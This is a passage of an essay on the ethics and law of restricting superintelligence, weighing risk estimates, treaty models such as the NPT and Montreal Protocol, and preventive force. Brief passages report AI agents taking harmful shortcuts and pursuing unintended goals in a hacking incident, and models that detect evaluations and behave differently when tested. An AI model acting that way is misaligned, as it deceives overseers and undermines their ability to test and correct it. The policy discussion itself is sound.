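Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the UN panel blamed a machine for a company's negligence. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They argue that harmful shortcuts were logical because the agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and few enforced rules. They also accuse the panel of reading human motives into text that a model produces only because it is plausible, given its training. They would make companies legally liable for damage without relying on a disputed story about catastrophe.

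They are probably right that better security would have prevented the break-in, and the panel itself calls neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson. But a system that takes harmful shortcuts is dangerous however its motives are described, and a more capable system could find more such shortcuts. Liability works much better for a hacked database than for extinction, because no one would survive extinction to sue.

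Other sceptics doubt claims about superintelligence itself. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also consider the suggestion that a sufficiently intelligent machine would arrive at good values by itself. Philosophers dispute this, and a machine that understood morality might still not act on it.

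Some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause at least one event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Expecting governments to respond is a sensible reason for a low estimate of the larger risk, but a government can't use that estimate as a reason to do nothing, because it is low only if governments act.

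More research may not narrow the range quickly. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about what would happen once AI began designing its own successors.

### The risk a person would accept

Even if people agreed on the probability, they would still have to decide whether it was too high. In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest risk of human extinction they would accept from continued AI development. His own was 2%. He reasoned that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity, and that the hope of AI saving people from them was worth that risk.

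The forecasts from 2026 make that reasoning harder to accept. The median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI advances rapidly, and attributes about two thirds of that risk to AI. Other causes account for only about five percentage points, so AI could remove no more than that. Aaronson could reply that the five points already take AI's help into account and would be higher without it.

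Häggström does not give his own Faust parameter. He says only that it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double digits.

US national security professionals answered a similar question for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050 that killed 10 million or more people, and 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, supported the survey, but the respondents included former senior officials and retired officers, who would not usually be expected to side with it. However, they were weighing the danger against an American advantage, and a Kenyan who gains nothing from American leadership has no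 reason to accept as much risk for it.

A Faust parameter is the amount of danger one person would accept, and there is no obvious way to combine 8 billion of them. Some people would accept none, so following the lowest figure would let a single person veto the decision. Following the median would expose up to half the world to more danger than they would accept.

Häggström warns against a simpler mistake, which is to apply the figure to each new model separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable again for GPT-6, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries a separate 2% risk, the chance of a catastrophe after *n* releases is

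1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the total risk is 18% after 10 releases, passes 50% at the 35th and reaches 87% after 100. To keep the total risk of 35 releases to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.058%, or 1 in 1,700.

The risks of successive releases may not be independent. If the danger comes from one flaw in the way every company trains its models, each safe release is some evidence that the flaw does not exist, and the total risk rises more slowly. But the evidence is weak if the flaw would do no harm until a model could overpower people. As Häggström describes it, Aaronson's 2% covers continued AI development as a whole, so Aaronson avoids the mistake of judging each release's risk alone. A government that licensed models one at a time could easily make that mistake, and would need to set a limit on the total risk.

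### Three rules for a disputed danger

Governments have to act before the experts agree, and they could follow several rules in the meantime. The table compares three.

| Rule | Building | Banning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Allowed if it saves more lives on average than it costs | Justified if it saves more lives on average than it costs |
| Burden of proof on the builder | Forbidden until the builder shows that the risk is small | Justified until then, once the danger is credible |
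| Precaution against catastrophe | Forbidden while certain conditions hold | Justified while they hold, unless the ban's own worst outcome is as bad |

Comparing expected values treats both sides alike, but somebody has to choose the probability of extinction. Suppose nine experts put it at 1% and a tenth puts it at 51%. The median is 1% and the average is 6%. If the break-even risk is 3.75%, as in the first calculation of lives lost to a launch and to a ban, then using the median leads to building and using the average leads to a ban, so whoever chooses between them also chooses the policy.

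The rule also gives implausible results when probabilities are tiny. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for a single product. Counting 10<sup>16</sup> possible future people raises the figure to 10 billion. On some estimates that include people in other galaxies, even a risk of 10<sup>−30</sup> would mean trillions of expected lives lost. Taken literally, this reasoning would rule out even crossing a street. Häggström therefore takes such calculations seriously but would not forbid a release because of them alone. The problem matters little if the risk is 1% or more, because ordinary arithmetic is then enough.

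Häggström prefers to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before releasing it. He thinks they cannot do so with present methods. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet in use, and a model clever enough to recognise a test might hide what it can do. Rendall and colleagues report that leading models can frequently tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Häggström also cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own. That level of confidence may be enough for releasing a chatbot, but not a superintelligence.

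For now, then, this rule amounts to a ban that any builder could end by proving its case. A country that wants to build might object that in a free society the burden of proof falls on those who would restrict others. That is fair up to a point. Mill asked for a "definite risk", and supporters of a ban should have to show that the danger is credible before they demand anything. Once they have, the builders should have to answer, because they would create the danger and hold most of the evidence. Governments already require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it. But if a superintelligence's failure would kill everyone, nobody could first test it on a few volunteers, as drug companies do with medicines.

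The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower rule in his 2006 article *A Core Precautionary Principle*. Adapting an idea from John Rawls, he argued that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when four conditions hold:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
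- The other options could lead to outcomes that they can hardly accept.
- The dangers are realistic, not merely imaginable.

The first condition holds because the UN panel found that there is no reliable estimate of how likely extinction is, a finding that Tucker and colleagues quote. Extinction also meets the third condition. Sceptics deny that the fourth holds, but the Hugging Face incident makes their position harder to defend, because AI agents pursued goals that their developers had not intended.

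The second condition holds for some of the people affected but not others. A healthy young Norwegian might care little about living to 1,000 if a ban guaranteed her an ordinary life. The Azerbaijani grandfather has no such guarantee, and he cares a great deal about a cure. A country with many patients like him could therefore argue that the rule does not apply to it, by the rule's own terms.

The worst outcome of a ban might be a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that superintelligence would have prevented. If such a disaster could kill everyone, both options have the same worst outcome and Gardiner's rule favours neither. If there would be survivors, as seems much more likely, the rule still favours a ban. It supports a temporary ban better than a permanent one, because researchers might eventually find reliable probabilities, and then the rule's first condition would no longer hold.

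The burden of proof is probably the best of the three because it depends least on a number nobody has. But someone has to judge whether it has been met, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model is a poor judge, as is a government that expects to profit from it. Slattery, discussing a late-2025 study of expert opinion with MIT Sloan, similarly said that the people best placed to reduce AI's risks are not those most likely to suffer from them.

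### When one mistaken government is enough

Letting each government judge for itself would be dangerous even if they were all honest, competent and equally concerned about the whole world. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article. When several people can each take an action alone, and each acts on their own estimate of whether it would do good, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. The larger the group, the more likely someone's estimate is badly wrong.

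Suppose a project to build superintelligence is in fact too dangerous, and ten states could each carry it out. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them builds is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%.

With only two capable states, such as the United States and China, it would be 19%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that a member of such a group defer to the others to some degree. That is hard in a race. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

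A veto has the opposite fault, because it lets the most pessimistic state decide for everybody. Suppose the project is safe, ten states can each block it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. There is then a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks a project that would have cured the grandfather.

A vote reduces both errors. The table keeps the same assumptions and varies the number of states that must approve before anyone may build.

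| States that must approve | A dangerous project goes ahead | A safe project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 10 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 6 of 10 | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 8 of 10 | 1 in 2.7 million | 7% |
| All 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

Requiring eight approvals instead of six makes sense for superintelligence, because the states can reconsider a safe project they rejected the following year, while extinction can't be reversed. Requiring all ten adds little protection and makes it about nine times as likely that sick people lose a treatment they could safely have had.

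These figures assume that governments make mistakes independently, but real governments would not. If all ten relied on the same company's safety tests, they would tend to be wrong together. If they always agreed, each error would have a 10% chance however many approvals the rule required. Giving every region its own scientists and evaluators, as the Call for Control proposes, would therefore make the vote better at catching mistakes, as well as helping poorer countries take part.

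Scientists can't make the whole judgement, however. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has a mandate to record where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. Such a panel could advise on whether a builder had shown the risk to be below 1%. It has no special authority to say that 1% is acceptable, because that depends on how people value a cure against the chance of losing everything. The peoples at risk would have to set the limit through their own representatives, preferably before any company or country applied to build, so that nobody could adjust the limit to suit the applicant.

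Under the draft ban from Scher and colleagues, no member could start a large training run without the approval of both an American and a Chinese inspector, which gives each country something close to a veto. If two honest judges each independently made mistakes 10% of the time, a safe project would be blocked 19% of the time and a dangerous one approved 1% of the time. But the two governments are rivals. Either could refuse a safe project because it would help the other, or because a third country had proposed it, and the remaining members could not outvote it.

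## What may be done to a country that refuses

Suppose the peoples of the world vote fairly to forbid superintelligence, and one government builds it anyway. That government may be in the wrong, but that doesn't by itself entitle other countries to bomb its data centres, just as a man's rightful conviction doesn't entitle his neighbours to burn down his house. Enforcement needs its own justification, which depends on who acts, whom the measure hurts and whether something milder would have worked.

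Even when there is no ban, a country can refuse to accept the danger of superintelligence. If an American company were building it, Pakistan might try to stop the work. The same principles should cover both cases, because a rule that lets Americans bomb a data centre near Karachi out of sincere fear also lets Pakistanis bomb one in Texas.

### The nuclear treaty and its holdouts

The usual model for a ban is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. It allows the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their bombs. Every other member promises never to acquire one and accepts inspections. In return, these members are entitled to help with peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers must negotiate in good faith towards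 disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not bind countries that have not joined, but it puts pressure on them by restricting trade. Members may not sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to any country without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can track the material. The preamble justifies these rules on the grounds that the spread of nuclear weapons would make nuclear war more likely, which would endanger everyone.

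The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and only nine have it today. This is partly because alliances protected countries that might otherwise have wanted their own bombs. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the treaty, armed themselves and faced limited consequences. In 2008 the main nuclear supplier countries exempted India from their trade restrictions.

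North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under a clause that lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if that member itself decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2011), North Korea gave notice in March 1993, objecting to a military exercise it called a "nuclear war rehearsal" and to a demand for special inspections. It suspended that notice, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Years of UN sanctions have not disarmed it. The draft ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent a similar exit by requiring a departing member to give up its AI chips first, but a government determined to build superintelligence might keep them.

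Members have also quarrelled over the unequal bargain. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together at the conference to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft text. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the draft also lost a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. The conference was the third in a row to fail, this time mainly because of a dispute about Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran objected to that sentence and to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

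Those attacks came in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026, while Iran was a member of the treaty. The board of the UN's nuclear agency had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, so the complaint was serious. But *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reports that by September Iranian lawmakers were pushing a bill to leave, with many arguing that membership would "bring nothing but losses". In November, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (Press TV, 2026), published by Iran's state broadcaster, carried a similar message from a senior member of parliament. A country deciding whether to let inspectors into its data centres would have reason to study this case.

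A ban on superintelligence could be fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because no country would be allowed to have one. But fewer failures would be safe. Humanity has so far survived four countries having nuclear weapons outside the treaty, while a single superintelligence that nobody controlled might be enough to cause human extinction.

### How the ozone treaty brought everyone in

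The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, if majorities of both the developing and the developed countries agree. The decision then binds even the members that voted against it. In practice, members have reached these decisions by consensus. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

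Members also stopped trading the chemicals, and some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. An outsider could avoid these limits by showing that it was obeying the same rules. Countries therefore faced pressure for damaging the ozone layer, or for refusing to show that they weren't, not merely for declining to sign. That pressure is easier to justify than the draft ban's default refusal to sell AI chips to any outsider.

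Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund that paid their additional costs. By 2009 every UN member had joined the treaty. Members have since phased out nearly all of the listed ozone-destroying chemicals, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Cheating did occur. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply.

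The ozone layer could recover from a few years of illegal CFC-11 production, but an extinction caused by superintelligence would be permanent. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, so a country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators. Narrow medical AI might provide some of the expected benefits of superintelligence, but probably not all of them, and nothing would replace the military advantage some governments hope for. Still, paying countries for what they give up and exempting non-members that comply from penalties would make a ban easier to accept without weakening it.

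### Resolution 1540

The Security Council can bind countries without asking them to sign a treaty. In April 2004, soon after the discovery that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology abroad, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It ordered every state to bar terrorists and other private groups by law from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. Supporters argued that existing treaties bound governments but left gaps that smugglers could exploit, and that one careless country could endanger all others.

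Pakistan voted in favour but objected to the Council's 15 governments making law for the whole world. Nearly every state has since reported on its laws, and many have passed new ones. But compliance is uneven, and the resolution sets no automatic penalty for ignoring it. Nobody knows how many attacks it has prevented.

A Security Council resolution like Resolution 1540 would suit superintelligence well, because private companies do most of the advanced work. The Council could order every state to stop companies on its territory from building superintelligence, which would close the gap left by countries that never joined a treaty. But the permanent members accepted Resolution 1540 partly because it did not restrict their own weapons. A resolution against superintelligence would restrict American and Chinese companies, so the Council could pass one only if both governments had already accepted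 a ban. The countries it bound would have even less say in the decision than they would under a negotiated treaty.

### Withheld chips, sanctions and sabotage

Refusing to sell AI chips is the mildest way to press a country that is building superintelligence or seems about to. No country has a general duty to sell another the means to endanger it. Refusal might also work, since Scher and colleagues point out that training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But the United States designs the leading chips and China increasingly makes its own, so this measure would put the least pressure on the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

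General sanctions harm people who have nothing to do with AI. If they cut off medicines or raised food prices, sick and poor people would suffer first, and in a dictatorship those people could not change their government's policy. Sanctions also often fail. After the attack on Iran in 2026, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, complained that years of condemnation and extensive sanctions had achieved little. It would be better to target the officials, companies and equipment behind the project first, and to announce in advance what would end the penalties.

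Sabotage could stop a project without killing anyone. The best-known example is the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. But secret sabotage gives the target no chance to answer the evidence against it, and an attacker might disable a data centre that hosts a hospital's records. Most international lawyers would also treat a cyberattack as a use of force if its effects resembled those of a bombing, though they disagree about milder cases.

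### When the endangered countries try to stop a builder

If superintelligence were not banned, countries that felt endangered by it could protest, sue or withhold supplies. In 1973 New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the Pacific and sent two navy frigates to the test zone, with a cabinet minister aboard. The ships drew attention to the tests but did not stop them. A country that sued the United States or China over superintelligence would struggle to get the case heard, because neither accepts the court's general jurisdiction.

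A few small countries, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, could slow an American superintelligence project more effectively than Pakistan could by any lawful means. The Dutch company ASML is the main supplier of the machines for making the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. A country that withheld the machines or chips would be declining to help, as the Swedish launch company did with the Harvard balloon, and the builders could not fairly treat that as an attack.

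International law sometimes excuses a state for an act that would otherwise be unlawful. When the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters in 1967 and began leaking oil, Britain tried to salvage it, then bombed the wreck to burn the oil. No government protested. The International Law Commission later cited this as an example of necessity, a plea available to a state that has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. But the ship was an abandoned wreck, and the oil was already in the sea. The plea cannot justify aggression against another state, and a government would describe an air raid on a working data centre in its territory as aggression.

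### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, except when the Security Council authorises force or when a state defends itself or an ally against an armed attack (D'Alessandra, 2026, *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*). Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must justify it to the Council.

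Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. The traditional standard comes from an exchange between Britain and the United States after British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837. It requires a need to act that is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". D'Alessandra distinguishes a modern reading that requires the attack to be close in time from one that requires only that the defender has a last window of opportunity to prevent it.

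Building superintelligence fits neither reading well. A company training a model to cure diseases is not preparing an armed attack, however deadly an accident might be. No one could tell beforehand which training run would produce a superintelligence, so no one could show that disaster was close. The last-window reading fits better, because it might be too late to act once a dangerous model escaped. But a frightened government could claim that any large training run was the last chance to act, and the exception would then permit war at almost any time.

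The 2026 attack on Iran shows how far a government can stretch these rules. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026) defends it as lawful self-defence against an imminent threat. Most international lawyers disagree, according to the Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). Yet Canada and Australia supported the attack, and Belgium's foreign minister said it broke the rules but was justified for global security. An attack over superintelligence would be even harder to defend in law, because the dangers of superintelligence are more disputed than those of a nuclear programme.

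The UN Security Council could authorise force without waiting for an attack, because it may act against any threat to international peace. This is the UN Charter's best way to deal with a distant danger, but the United States and China could veto any resolution against themselves. A coalition could also break the law just by announcing that it would bomb anyone who built superintelligence, because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be.

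### Preventive force with penalties for error

Some philosophers think the law should leave more room for acting early. Buchanan and Keohane's *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) defines preventive force as military action against a harm that is neither under way nor imminent. It argues that a state could justify such force only within rules that hold it to account, and proposes this procedure:

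1. A state that wants to act signs a contract with a diverse group of states, accepting the rules in advance.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council.
3. If it attacks, an impartial body later examines whether its claims were accurate and its actions proportionate.
4. Depending on the findings, penalties fall on the states that attacked or on those that opposed the attack.

If the Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar checks. Powerful countries could be required to hand over compensation money beforehand so that they couldn't refuse to pay it later. Buchanan and Keohane wrote soon after the United States invaded Iraq to destroy weapons it never found. Their scheme would have made that mistake expensive, and it would also discourage governments from opposing every intervention out of habit.

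*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) objects that the scheme does not explain how a state can be liable to attack for aggression that others only expect from it. This objection is strong when a government is merely suspected of planning a war, but weaker when a country is already building superintelligence, because the construction itself puts others at risk. Even a justified attack could still wrong the technicians in the data centre and the families living nearby, because they may have had no say in the project.

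The scheme is weaker here because inspectors could find out after a raid whether a data centre had been training a forbidden model, but not whether that model would have killed anyone. It could also penalise governments that attacked needlessly, but not those that wrongly prevented an attack, because everyone would be dead. Reviewers could still ask whether each government had judged the evidence reasonably at the time, which is the better test.

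Buchanan and Keohane later became sceptical of letting a coalition of democracies authorise force. They were more sympathetic to states choosing in advance which other states could approve an intervention. Under a ban, each member could likewise choose in advance who could order its data centres shut. That would respect consent more than a raid would, though it would do nothing about countries that stayed out.

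### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on fear of sabotage, instead of a common authority, to stop countries from building superintelligence. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the AI company Scale AI. They argue that no great power will let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival could lose control of it, which could kill everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone. Each would therefore sabotage the other's project, and since both know this, neither should dare to build one. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

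The threats would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then open sabotage, and finally physical attack. To keep a clash from spreading, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to one another, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They describe the standoff as temporary and expect it to encourage agreements on verification. They doubt that a voluntary halt would hold, because militaries want the abilities it would forbid.

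The threat of mutual sabotage does constrain the great powers, and it may be the only thing that stops either of them. But it explains very little about what would make a decision legitimate. Two governments would decide how much danger everyone else must bear, and they might agree to tolerate a project that terrified the rest of the world. They could sabotage a project in Pakistan, but Pakistan could hardly threaten theirs.

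Deterrence by sabotage may also be less stable than nuclear deterrence. A government can usually tell when a nuclear missile has hit it, but it may not know whether a failed training run was caused by sabotage or a programming error. It also can't easily see how close a rival is to superintelligence, so it could strike too late for deterrence to work, or so early that it risks a war over a much less capable system. Better inspections would reduce both errors, but they require some of the cooperation that the strategy was meant to do without.

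### Necessity, proportionality and nuclear war

Whatever the legal route, force would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. It is unnecessary if withholding chips would be enough, disproportionate if it does more harm than it can be expected to prevent, and not a last resort while the builder is still negotiating seriously. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic objected to the attack on Iran on this last ground because it came during talks, Middle East Eye reported.

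Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Buchanan and Keohane note that Britain and France had better evidence against Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but that by then Germany was harder to stop. With superintelligence, a government may be able to stop a half-built data centre by withholding its chips, but if it waits for better evidence, the model may be finished and its owners may have already copied it elsewhere.

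Proportionality depends on how much risk an attack removes, which is much less than the whole danger from superintelligence. Suppose a suspected project has a 50% chance of succeeding, that success would carry a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that bombing has a 20% chance of ending the danger for good instead of merely delaying it. The attack then removes

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1%,

or 80 million expected deaths out of 8 billion people. If it started a nuclear war that killed 2 billion, it would lose more lives on average than it saved whenever the chance of that war was above

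80 million / 2 billion = 4%.

Few people would be confident that an attack on American, Chinese or Russian soil carried less risk than that. I. L. Claude, a scholar whom Buchanan and Keohane quote, compared the Council's veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit, because the veto shuts the Council down before the great powers can use it to fight one another. The veto protects builders unfairly, but it may also prevent a nuclear war.

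The same calculation would justify far too much force against weak countries. By late March 2026, the war with Iran had killed nearly 2,000 people across the region, D'Alessandra reports. If an attack killed that many people and did no other harm, counting expected deaths would justify it even if it removed a risk of extinction of only 1 in 4 million. Other countries could then bomb Kenya over a suspicion that nobody would act on against North Korea, which would give Kenya a reason to want nuclear weapons. Expected deaths therefore cannot be the only test, and the standard of evidence should be the same for weak and strong countries.

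The war also harmed bystanders. Iran retaliated against countries that had taken no part in the attack, and D'Alessandra lists Azerbaijan among the places the retaliation reached. At the UN conference, Iran's delegate said that 168 students had died in their classrooms on the first day. A war meant to save the girl in the village from superintelligence could kill her, and no one would have asked her about that risk either.

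### If survival is at stake

People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone have a strong argument for using force. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if any cause could justify limited military action, or even war if the builder escalates, saving the human race would. It says governments should first make every effort to warn a builder, so that nobody misjudges how they would respond. If the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all said clearly that they would defend themselves against any attempt to build superintelligence, even a leader who doubted the danger would probably not try.

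The argument for attacking becomes stronger as the danger becomes more certain. If a successful project had a 95% chance of causing extinction instead of 10%, the attack in the earlier example would remove 9.5 percentage points of risk, and the break-even chance of nuclear war would rise from 4% to 38%. A nuclear war would also probably leave survivors, who could rebuild. Someone who sincerely believed extinction was that likely would find it strange to let everyone die because the Charter was not written with this problem in mind.

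An old legal doctrine supports them. Shany and Cohen describe a right of self-preservation, popular in the nineteenth century, under which a state's survival came before its other obligations. Most lawyers think the UN Charter replaced it. But in 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to say whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. Shany and Cohen see traces of the doctrine in Israel's case for attacking Iran, though they consider its return dangerous because any state could abuse it. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to them, calls the attack a clear violation of the Charter.

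Abuse of the survival argument is a serious risk even if everybody is honest. A government that expects a foreign superintelligence to enslave its people fears for its survival as sincerely as one that expects extinction, and so might a government that believes only its own superintelligence can protect it from a hostile neighbour. If sincere fear were enough to justify an attack, each of them could bomb the others. The argument therefore needs evidence that can persuade people who don't already share the fear, and some of those people should come from the country facing attack.

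The website also cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for limited force. Trump said that strike had "obliterated" the nuclear sites. Eight months later he went to war with Iran, partly to end the same nuclear threat, and the war was still going on in October 2026, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). A single raid may only lead a government to hide its next project better.

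The argument is strongest for the coalition the website imagines. If all the great powers had stopped building superintelligence and let others check that they had, a clear threat against one remaining builder would pose little risk of nuclear war and might never have to be carried out. That builder would also find it hard to claim it was only keeping up with a rival. If either the United States or China were still building, a threat against a smaller country would be hypocritical, and a threat by one against the other could start a nuclear war.
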